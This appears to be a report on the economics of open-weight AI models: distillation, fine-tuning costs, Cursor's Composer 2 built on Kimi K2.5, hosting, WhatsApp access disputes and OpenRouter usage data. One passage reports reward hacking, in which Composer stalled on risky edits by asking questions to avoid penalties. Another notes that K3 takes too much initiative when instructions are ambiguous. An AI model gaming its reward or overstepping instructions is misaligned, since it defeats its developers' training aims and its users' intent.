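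The student can also learn to recover from its mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, whose 2011 paper Taboga cites on how errors compound, proposed letting the student act for itself and then asking the teacher what it should have done. In Anthropic's account, DeepSeek did something similar by having Claude grade answers, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Distillers can also use a model to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. A student trained in these ways learns from its own attempts, including the bad ones, so Taboga's objection applies much less to it.

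Taboga's other reason is that developers now hide or summarise the long chains of reasoning that models write before they answer, which would be the most useful material to copy. This makes distillation harder but not impossible. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Taboga concludes that nobody yet knows how long an advantage in data will last.

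A developer that publishes its weights can no longer hide the model's reasoning. Anyone who downloads them can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, and a student model learns more from these probabilities than from the chosen token alone. An open release therefore passes on much of what the model learned from the developer's practice tasks and user feedback, even if that data stays private. New usage data still goes only to whoever has the users.

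## Who can adapt a released model, and at what cost

Almost anyone can fine-tune a small model once its weights are public, but most people have no computer that could even load Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cost also depends on how much someone wants to change the model, since teaching it a writing style takes far less computing than making it a better programmer.

### What adaptation involves

Adapting a released model usually starts with collecting examples. A law firm that wants a model to draft letters in the firm's style might collect a few thousand requests, pair each with a good letter, and remove mistakes and confidential client information. Training then adjusts the model so that it is more likely to write letters like these.

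The most thorough way to adapt a model is to adjust every weight. This takes far more memory than running the model, because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each weight. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published a method that needs less memory, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them.

A language model keeps its weights in large tables. Suppose one table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds a correction to this table, made by multiplying two thin tables, one with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and the other with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, the thin tables contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Such a correction can represent only fairly simple changes, which are often enough for a style or a format but may not be enough for a large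 body of new knowledge.

Reinforcement learning needs practice tasks rather than finished answers. It can be expensive because the model has to make several attempts at each task, and a programming model also needs a working computer to practise on.

The developer then has to check that the model has improved at the actual task. Cursor, for example, rewarded its Composer model partly for the edits it made to people's code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it was not penalized for code it did not write. Jackson and colleagues caught the problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

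In Mozilla's survey, 18% of developers named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising as a challenge of using open models. More named computing costs (27%) and maintenance (24%). The survey may understate how hard fine-tuning is, because developers who never tried it had little reason to report difficulty.

### The cost for a small and a very large model

Adjusting every weight with a standard method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight itself, two for the change computed from the latest examples, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for running averages that steady the training. With LoRA, the original weights need only two bytes each, or half a byte if the developer stores them less precisely.

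| Memory needed | 7 billion parameters | 1.04 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting every weight | 112 GB | 16,640 GB |
| LoRA, two bytes per weight | 14 GB | 2,080 GB |
| LoRA, half a byte per weight | 3.5 GB | 520 GB |

The LoRA figures leave out the memory needed for the correction itself and for the text being processed. These might add a few gigabytes for the small model, so LoRA fits on a high-end gaming card with 24 GB of memory. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) puts the current price of such a card at about $3,400, up from $1,600 in 2023. Many hobbyists and nearly all companies could afford one.

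The larger model in the table is the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 GB of memory, so adjusting every weight would take at least 58 of them. At $5 an hour per chip, that would cost about $7,000 a day. LoRA would fit on one eight-chip server, for about $960 a day. Even a small company could therefore make modest changes to a trillion-parameter model.

Ambitious changes cost much more because the chips have to run for longer and the model has to practise. If the model made 16 attempts at each of 50,000 programming tasks, using 50,000 tokens per attempt, it would generate 40 billion tokens. At $2.50 per million tokens, Cursor's price for output from its Composer 2 model, the attempts alone would cost $100,000. A company that runs its own machines might generate the tokens for less, but it would also have to pay for the computers that run the practice tasks, the training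 itself and failed experiments.

### The Llama leak

Meta announced its first Llama models in February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It published the code for running them and described the public sources of their training data, but it gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, and only for noncommercial use. The weights leaked about a week later. Anyone could then get them, but outsiders still lacked Meta's prepared training data, its computers, and permission to sell products that used the models.

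Adapted versions appeared within weeks. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which ran Llama on ordinary computers instead of expensive Nvidia hardware. Lee and colleagues explain that it stored the weights less precisely so that the smallest model would fit in those computers' memory. Researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to make Alpaca by fine-tuning the same model on 52,000 instructions and answers from an OpenAI model. Another academic group trained Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, and said training cost about $300.

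Closed products kept growing after a leaked Google memo argued in May 2023 that cheap fine-tuning would let open-source developers beat the leading companies. Azoulay and colleagues cite reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users in January 2023 and 100 million weekly users by November, when more than two million developers were using OpenAI's API.

One reason is that the cheap models were worse than they looked. Later in 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested models that developers had trained to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters liked the answers, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, they closed little of the gap between their starting models and ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from a better starting model than from more imitation. OpenAI had also moved further ahead by releasing GPT-4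 in March. Most ChatGPT users also wanted a website that worked and had no interest in running a model themselves.

The leak still let many more people build on Llama. But it is a poor natural experiment, because academics could already apply for the weights, and in July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Without the leak, some developers would have adapted other open models instead.

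### Who uses the derivatives

Counting derivative models greatly overstates how many matter. In 2024 Cailean Osborne and colleagues published a study of about 348,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. They found that 1% of the models received 99% of the downloads, and more than 70% had none. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while automated software may download the same file every day.

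Outsiders' versions can still become very popular. Lee and colleagues cite research by Longpre and others on loosely organised communities whose derivatives sometimes spread more widely than the original model. They also cite evidence that most models change little after publication, while the people and tools around them shift to newer releases.

People who can take their tools and skills from one model to the next depend less on the developer of the original. The openness trap in Xu and colleagues' economic model also tends to disappear when people can do this.

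### How Cursor built Composer 2

The maker of Cursor had a successful programming tool before it had a strong model of its own, and relied heavily on models from its competitors. On 19 March 2026 it launched Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* points out that the launch post did not identify the base model. Moonshot's Kimi account then congratulated Cursor and named Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Willison (2026) quotes the statement, which said that Cursor accessed the model through the hosting company Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership" but gave no financial terms.

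The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) says Cursor considered three Chinese open-weight models: Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2.5 did best on questions about programming, but DeepSeek V3.2 did better on the other two tests. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. All three did quite well, so Cursor probably could have managed without Kimi K2.5, but it would have had more difficulty without any strong open model.

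Very few of those who download an open model could adapt it in anything like the way Cursor adapted Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued pretraining the model, mostly on code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in copies of the environment its customers use, with the same tools. It updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and never trained on the same task twice. The work used chips in three regions of the world and a system that can run hundreds of thousands of separate training environments in each cluster.

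Cursor compared the results with Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on three tests, running all the models in its own software:

| Score, % | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (tasks from Cursor's own engineers) | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (work through typed commands) | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (faults in public software) | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

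The improvement on CursorBench is large, but Cursor wrote that test and trained Composer 2 for the same kind of work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 using its own software, almost the same as Composer 2's score. The extra training therefore helped most with the work Cursor's customers do and the tools they use, which may be exactly what a company that sells one product needs.

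It is harder to tell how much Cursor's customer data contributed. Cursor chose training tasks to match common uses of its product, which it could see better than an outsider could. But it has not published how much of the training data came from customers, and Jackson and colleagues measured the gains from customers' reactions on the previous model, Composer 1.5.

Composer 2.5 followed in May and started from the same version of Kimi K2.5. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and 85% of the computing went into the additional training. If the total includes Moonshot's original training, Cursor used nearly six times as much computing as Moonshot had. Cursor therefore had to pay for its advantage over others who downloaded the same free weights.

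### The sale to SpaceX

By April 2026, Cursor was "bottlenecked by compute", according to its announcement *Cursor partners with SpaceX on model training*. Cursor planned to train on the Colossus supercomputer of xAI, which SpaceX owns. The deal also gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts*. When SpaceX explained the deal, it praised Cursor's "leading product and distribution to expert software engineers" but did not mention Cursor's models.

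SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. By then, Cursor was presenting Grok 4.6 as an early example of what the two companies could build together, so Cursor may not need Moonshot's weights for much longer.

Quartz (2026) reports that investors valued Cursor at $2.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $29.3 billion that November, before Composer 2. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) put its annualized revenue at about $2.6 billion when SpaceX agreed to buy it. From the deal's closing to the end of September, Cursor brought in $608 million, according to a SpaceX filing cited by 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). That is a pace of about $4.6 billion a year.

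Composer 2 cannot explain all of the doubling in Cursor's value between November and the sale, since revenue was growing quickly and SpaceX badly wanted business customers for its AI. The earlier valuation also does not prove that open weights were unimportant, because Cursor has not said which model the first Composer came from.

### Did the weights or Cursor's other assets matter more?

Both clearly helped, but they made each other more valuable only if Cursor's training improved a strong starting model by more than it would have improved a weak one. Cursor ran a related experiment in which it gave three copies of a small Qwen model different amounts of extra training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that were better at predicting code before the reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. This shows that a better starting model leads to a better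 result, but not that reinforcement learning improved the better model by more.

The business case that open weights complement data and deployment access is stronger. Any competitor could download Kimi K2.5, so the weights alone gave Cursor no advantage over others who did. But they reduced the advantage of Anthropic and OpenAI, which supplied models to Cursor while selling rival programming tools. Cursor could use the weights unusually well because it already had paying customers, a product to test the model in, and engineers who could train it. Without any open model, it would have had to train a base model itself when it was short of computing power.

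This result fits premise 2 of the argument because most of the visible money went to the company with the customers. It fits step 4 less well because Moonshot could not take back weights it had already published, although Cursor did build on another company's model, as Azoulay and colleagues expected of start-ups.

The supplier of a closed model can withdraw it. OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access on 12 November 2026, then extended it without giving an end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Open weights gave Cursor some protection against such a decision, but it still didn't have enough chips. To get them, it joined a much larger company less than five months after launching Composer 2.

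## Serving, distribution and trust

Cursor already had a product to put Kimi K2.5 into. Most others who download a model still need everything else that makes it useful to a customer. They can rent much of this, but a few companies control the apps through which most people reach an assistant, and those companies may keep rivals out.

### What a single request needs

Suppose an employee at an insurance company asks an AI assistant whether a customer's policy covers damage from last night's storm, and asks for a draft reply. Taboga lists five things a deployed service needs besides the model, and this request uses all of them.

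The request first goes to the *harness*, the software that manages the model. The harness adds standing instructions and the earlier conversation, cuts the text to a length the model can handle and sends it to the model. The model can't open the customer's file itself, so it writes a request to see it. The harness checks that the employee has permission, fetches the file and passes it to the model. A long job may repeat this loop hundreds of times, and the harness also has to detect when a step fails.

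The customer database and the email program are *tools*. The assistant also needs *grounding infrastructure*, meaning search systems that find current or private information missing from the model's training data, such as details of last night's storm. An index of the insurer's own policies is fairly easy to build, but it is much harder to index the whole web and pick the right page within a second or two.

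*Serving infrastructure* covers the chips, memory and network that run the model, and the software that divides them among users. It partly determines how fast the model generates text. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the model produced about 33 tokens per second, less than half as many as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Finally, the insurer needs *operational and contractual guarantees*. It will want to know how often the service may fail, who can read its customers' claims and whom it can sue.

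A weights file includes none of these, but some are easy to get elsewhere. Anyone can write a harness, for example, and many programmers publish theirs for free.

Companies compete harder over tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to other software. In May 2026 Anthropic bought Stainless, the leading supplier of programs that make a company's existing software work with MCP. The price was more than $300 million, according to an analysis that Anthropic's Claude mostly wrote and O'Reilly republished. The standard remains open and Stainless still has one major independent competitor, so the purchase mainly hurts small companies that can't spare engineers to switch.

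### The pause on Kimi subscriptions

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 through its own apps and API in mid-July 2026. Within 48 hours, demand had pushed its machines close to their limit, according to TechNode (2026). Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions on 19 July. Existing subscribers could still renew or upgrade, according to Moonshot AI's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026), but the company could not say when its new plans would go on sale.

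Taboga treats the pause as direct evidence that a first-rate model is not a complete product without the capacity to serve it. That is true of any model, but the pause is weaker evidence about open weights than it seems, because Moonshot did not publish K3's weights until 27 July. During the first week of the pause, K3 was still closed, so no other company could serve the customers Moonshot turned away.

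Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, explained the appeal of releasing open weights in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, which appeared before K3's weights were released. Chinese developers are short of chips under US export controls, but they can publish their weights so their models can run on machines that other companies have already paid for. Chan expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer K3.

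Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed eleven hosts for the model in late October, including Moonshot itself, Amazon, Databricks and Together AI. The hosts' versions scored between 95% and 101% of the reference result on a set of test questions, so customers got nearly the same model from every host. However, Databricks accepted much shorter inputs than the others.

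Moonshot trained K3, but its service was the least reliable of the eleven that hosted the model. Errors, rate limits or timeouts caused 8.8% of its requests to fail, while eight of the other hosts had a failure rate of 0.0%. Moonshot had just begun selling K3.1 Pro, which may have left fewer machines for K3.

The hosts compete much less on price. CloudPrice lists Microsoft's Azure, Databricks and Fireworks at Moonshot's own rates, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. DeepInfra charges 5% less and Amazon 10% more. A customer using 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens a month would pay $855 at DeepInfra, $900 at Moonshot and $990 at Amazon.

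Prices for the older Kimi K2.6 vary far more. According to Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, the same customer would pay from $204 to $315 a month, and half of the model's 22 hosts charge less than Moonshot.

Hardware costs don't seem to explain why K3's price is so uniform. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* reports costs of $0.08 to $0.26 per million tokens, input and output combined, depending on the chip. At those rates, serving the customer's 180 million tokens would cost less than $50. Hosts also have to pay for staff and idle machines, and their customers may use a costlier mix of input and output than the test did, but they still seem to have a lot of room to cut prices.

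Moonshot's licence is one possible reason that hosts have not charged less. For K2, released in July 2025, large businesses only had to display the model's name, as Willison notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). For K3, nearly every large host needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. If those agreements include a fee, K3 is closer to the closed model in the worked example, where the developer collects money from every host. Hosts with enough of the newest chips to run K3 may also be busy already and have nothing to gain by charging less.

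Publishing the weights therefore gave K3 much more serving capacity than Moonshot had, but it has not yet led to the price competition expected under premise 1.

### Running a model on one's own machines

People can also avoid hosts if a smaller model is good enough. K3 scored 57 at launch on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single server is 10 points below the top of that index, and the best that runs on a single chip is 23 points below.

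Many people who run models this way use llama.cpp, Gerganov's program for ordinary computers, and popular apps such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it. To find out who maintains it, Lee and colleagues collected the 7,681 code contributions the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the contributions by the files changed, and matched contributors to employers using project membership, email addresses and public profiles. They also read company statements, blogs and project discussions to work out why companies took part.

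Individuals made about 65% of the contributions in the project's first months and about 30% by 2026. The core team and companies made most of the rest. Hardware makers have a clear motive to contribute, because people are more likely to buy a chip that runs popular models well. Nvidia's engineers went from making almost none of the contributions to Vulkan, a part of the program meant to work on any maker's graphics chips, to making about half. One of their contributions added support for a feature that only Nvidia's chips have.

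Model developers do little of this work. Lee and colleagues looked at 69 model families with at least five contributions each, and the median developer had made none of the contributions for its own models. The core team and people with no known employer did most of the work.

In February 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hired Gerganov and the core team of llama.cpp, a leading program for running those models. The program can download models directly from the site. Lee and colleagues argue that running models locally weakens the cloud companies but gives new influence to whoever controls the default ways to get and run models.

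That influence has limits. Anyone is still free to copy and change the code, so dissatisfied users could start a fork, as Redis users did. Hugging Face also has good reason to look neutral, since Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD have all invested in it. It reportedly turned down another $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant investor.

Contribution counts alone are a weak measure of power. One contribution may fix a typo while another adds support for a new kind of chip, and the counts don't measure how many people use the result or who earns money from it. Individuals' share can also fall because companies write more code, even if individuals write as much as before. Some people whom Lee and colleagues could not match to an employer may still have one.

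### What developers find difficult

In May 2026, Mozilla and SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers worldwide who were adding AI to their applications. Among those using open models, 51% had them in production, compared with 63% for closed models, according to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models*.

This 12-point gap overstates how far behind open models are. More developers use open models than closed ones, so about 40% of everyone in the survey had an open model in production (79% × 51%), against about 45% for closed models (71% × 63%). Open models are also cheap to try, and some users may never have planned to launch anything with them.

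The cost of computing was the most common complaint about open models, followed closely by security, privacy or compliance (26%), maintenance, deployment complexity (23%) and a lack of specialised support (22%). Only 17% said the models did not perform well enough. Developers who had given up on open models named operating problems more often than current users did, but named cost and compliance about as often as current users did.

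SlashData concludes that better tools and hosting would help open-model users more than better models would. Its main evidence is a comparison by company size. The share of closed-model users with one in production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share for open models rises only from 53% to 57%. SlashData reasons that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large companies would do much better than small ones with open models too. But large companies tend to have stricter legal and security reviews, which could cancel out the benefit of having more engineers.

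Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it has an interest in blaming the tools rather than the models when it explains why open models lag. Its report that they lag is easier to trust than its explanation, because Mozilla has no such motive for reporting a lag.

### Contracts and audits

A bank, hospital or government office usually needs more than its programmers' approval to adopt a model. Its lawyers and security staff may require an independent audit, a commitment to keep data in a certain country and a supplier that will accept legal liability. Taboga points out that a model file downloaded from the internet comes with none of these.

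A cloud company that hosts the file can provide many of them. An insurer that already buys computing from Amazon or Microsoft can get K3 from the same supplier, whose security its staff have probably already reviewed. This also reduces one risk of using a Chinese model. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. That is a serious concern if the insurer sends customers' claims to Moonshot, but a much smaller one if an American or European company runs the model on its own machines.

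The host's paperwork does not guarantee how the model will behave. Moonshot acknowledges that K3 can take too much initiative when instructions are ambiguous, and the model has this tendency no matter who hosts it. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they can't fully examine.

The need for trust therefore protects established companies, but many of them are cloud providers that sell open models as readily as closed ones. It gives OpenAI or Anthropic a much larger advantage over Moonshot's own service than over Moonshot's model running on Amazon's servers.

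### The cost of switching

A company that already uses a closed model may stay with it even if an open one would do the job. Its employees have built up conversations that are hard to move. Its engineers have given the assistant access to internal systems and written prompts and tests to suit that model's behavior. Taboga counts these as switching costs, and a new supplier has to offer enough to make up for them.

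Whether a company can recover the cost of switching AI models depends heavily on how much it spends on AI. Suppose switching takes $90,000 of engineers' time and cuts the company's AI bill by 60%. A company that spends $50,000 a month would recover the cost in three months. One that spends $1,000 a month would take more than twelve years, though its systems might also be simpler to move. Taboga cites the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

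Open weights make it much easier for a company to change hosts. It can move to another host of the same model and keep its prompts and tests, because the model behaves almost the same way there. A customer who leaves the developer of a closed model usually has to change models as well. Half of the developers in SlashData's survey already use both open and closed models, which should make it easier for them to shift work between the two.

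### Default placement and the WhatsApp dispute

Most consumers use whatever assistant they find in their phone, browser, office software or messaging app, and never choose a host or a model. Google puts Gemini in Android and Chrome, Microsoft puts Copilot in Word and Excel, and Meta puts Meta AI in WhatsApp. A rival has to persuade people to install something new or leave the app they are using, and a free model doesn't help much with that.

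Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside WhatsApp, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition, orders WhatsApp access restored*. Meta had announced in October 2025 that it would shut them out. Its new terms barred companies from using WhatsApp's business service if AI was the main thing they offered, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. A shop could still use a chatbot to answer customers. The rule depended on the kind of service, so an assistant built on open weights had no advantage over one built on a closed model.

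The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025. Meta then offered to let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but the Commission provisionally found in April that the fee amounted to another ban, according to PPC Land. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms while the investigation continues, until June 2029 at the latest. The competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Kelvin Chan, Associated Press, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta replied that the order gives OpenAI and other very large companies free use of a product that many European businesses pay for.

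Meta also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August. The law firm Slaughter and May, which represents Meta, notes that the Commission had issued a temporary order only once before under current EU competition law.

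Meta's first argument is somewhat convincing for the largest rivals. ChatGPT became popular through its own website and app, without being offered inside another company's. But a start-up that few people have heard of gains much more from being offered in an app that its customers already open every day.

In the worked example, the favoured host kept most of the profit because rivals had to spend more to reach each user. Meta's ban and fee had that effect in WhatsApp, and the Commission could remove both with an order because they were only terms of use. As with Google's Android contracts, part of the power of distribution depends on what regulators allow.

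Meta is still closing access to WhatsApp where regulators have not stepped in. On 4 December 2026, it gave Twin, a Paris start-up that offers a personal assistant on WhatsApp, 30 days to stop sending ordinary replies there (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Gives French AI Assistant Twin 30 Days to Leave WhatsApp*). The notice exempts Brazil, Türkiye and the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Unless Meta reverses its decision, Twin's users in Paris can keep using the assistant on WhatsApp after 4 January, but those in London and New York will lose it.

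## What prices, usage and financial markets show

If an open model is nearly as good as the best closed one and costs much less, customers should move to it unless something else holds them back. How many move is therefore a rough test of premise 2, that a good service or a lasting business takes more than weights. The result has changed a lot since 2025 and depends on whether one counts tokens or dollars.

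### The capability gap in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by how long ago a closed model reached the level of today's best open model. It uses the Progress Index, a scale from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

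This lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. That rule is generous to open models, and the average gap grows to six months if the open model's main score has to be higher.

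Both estimates probably understate how far open models lag, partly because the developers of open models may tune them more heavily for public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The estimates also leave out models that the leading laboratories have built but not released. This omission matters less for prices than for judging who is ahead in research, because customers can't buy unreleased models.

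The gap between open and closed models varies a lot by task. In Mozilla's September comparison, K3 did best at building website interfaces. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points on a chess-style rating scale, which implies that graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. An open model may therefore work as well as a closed one for writing short product descriptions but much less well for analysing long contracts.

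### Prices and usage in 2025

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) examined what customers did when they had a choice of models. They collected prices and daily token counts from May to September 2025 for the models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account, and matched these data with benchmark scores. They estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the inference market.

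Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and brought in about 96% of the revenue. In one week in September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on DeepSeek's, which earned more than any other open models. Yet open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2024, an open model took 27 weeks on average to match the best closed model's GPQA score, compared with 13 weeks a year later.

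Some customers passed up models that looked better and cheaper. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, yet developers used GPT-4.1 far more. After adjusting for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones. The habits, contracts and trust that keep customers with a supplier could explain much of this difference, so they don't claim that openness caused it.

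The prices also fit premise 1, that publishing weights lowers what anyone can charge for a model. Sixteen companies sold DeepSeek-V3 through OpenRouter and competed on price and speed, while Anthropic, Amazon and Google all charged the same price for Claude Sonnet 4. Among open models, those with more hosts tended to be cheaper. That correlation was weak, though, and may partly reflect size, because small models are cheap to run and easy to host.

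### Why the price gap appears as both sixfold and eightfold

Accounts of Nagle and Yue's study often give two figures that don't match. Taboga, for instance, reports that closed models cost about six times as much as open ones, but also gives prices of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, which is a ratio of about eight. MIT Sloan gives a difference of 87%, which also implies a ratio of about eight.

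Both ratios come from the original paper but cover different periods. Between May and September 2025, open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones on average. The $1.86 and $0.23 are averages for the summer alone. Nagle and Yue do not reconcile the two ratios. They weight every model by its usage, so the ratio can change when customers switch models even if no seller changes a price.

A sixfold price difference fits the rest of the data better. Open models had 20.67% of the tokens and 4.18% of the revenue, so closed models earned about six times as much per token. This is only a rough check, because the revenue figures include output tokens while the price averages use input prices alone.

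Neither ratio compares similar products. Customers bought many tokens from small, cheap open models and many from large, expensive closed ones, and the averages reflect that mix. A customer who replaced a closed model with an equally good open one might save much more or much less.

### Where the $25 billion estimate comes from

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could save by switching to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that had a cheaper open alternative with a higher benchmark score. They calculated what customers would have paid if all the traffic to those closed models had gone to the alternatives. They repeated this with four benchmarks and with three rules for choosing an open model when several were suitable.

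Total spending on OpenRouter fell by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%. Nagle and Yue applied the median to an estimated $35.1 billion of worldwide spending on API inference in 2025, which gives savings of $24.8 billion. With other estimates of the market and the savings rate, the savings range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The market estimate is shaky. It starts from a survey-based figure of $8.6 billion in spending for the first half of 2025 and assumes exponential growth, which puts second-half spending at about three times that. If spending had stayed level, the same method would give savings of about $12 billion. The estimate also assumes that OpenRouter's customers represent the whole market, which Nagle and Yue call "a very strong assumption".

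A benchmark score is also a poor guide to whether one model can replace another, because a model may answer science questions better and still fail more often on a long programming job. The calculation also assumes that prices stay fixed, but hosts would need far more machines to handle that much traffic, and closed developers would probably respond with discounts.

Even if the estimate is right, most of the $25 billion would be a transfer from closed developers to their customers, so the economy as a whole would gain much less.

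Nagle and Yue also did the reverse calculation and found that if open models disappeared, their users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year, because cheap closed models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite could replace many of them. By the same reasoning, some of the $25 billion could come from switching to a cheaper closed model. But the reverse calculation assumes that closed developers would keep their prices the same after their cheapest competitors had gone. Nagle and Yue think open models probably hold those prices down, so the true value of open models is likely higher.

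### Why a flat line does not measure price sensitivity

A larger study of the same marketplace seems to suggest that customers hardly care about price. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz, analysed more than 100 trillion tokens. The trend line relating models' prices to their usage is nearly flat.

A line relating usage to price across different models does not measure elasticity, which is the percentage change in use that a 1% change in price would cause. Suppose model A costs $1 per million tokens and model B costs $5 but is much better. If each processes a billion tokens a day, a line plotting usage against price is flat. Yet if the seller of B cut its price to $1, nearly all of A's customers might move to B. The line is flat because better models tend to cost more, and would be even if every customer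 were very sensitive to price.

Measuring how much usage responds to price requires a price change unrelated to a model's quality or popularity. Mozilla reports that DeepSeek raised its output prices sharply on 16 August 2026, the first such increase by a developer of open models. Comparing usage before and after the increase would be more informative than comparing different models, but DeepSeek may have raised its prices because demand was already growing. A host could run a much better test by offering discounts to randomly chosen customers.

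Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025, up from the fifth that Nagle and Yue found for the middle of the year. Usage jumped when developers released strong open models and stayed higher afterwards, which suggests that customers kept using the models after trying them. Chinese open models went from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

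### The change in 2026

The shift towards open models then became much faster. Taboga compares total usage on OpenRouter with usage of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models from the four laboratories | All other models | Four laboratories' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
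| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four laboratories' share hardly changed in the year after DeepSeek released R1, then fell by almost two-thirds in six months. Their volume nearly tripled in those six months, but usage of other models grew faster. Over the whole period, the four laboratories' volume grew nearly fortyfold.

Most of those other models were open. In mid-2026, the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models generated 69% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classified as open or closed. By August, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. DeepSeek also overtook Google in requests that month, after Google led for 51 weeks.

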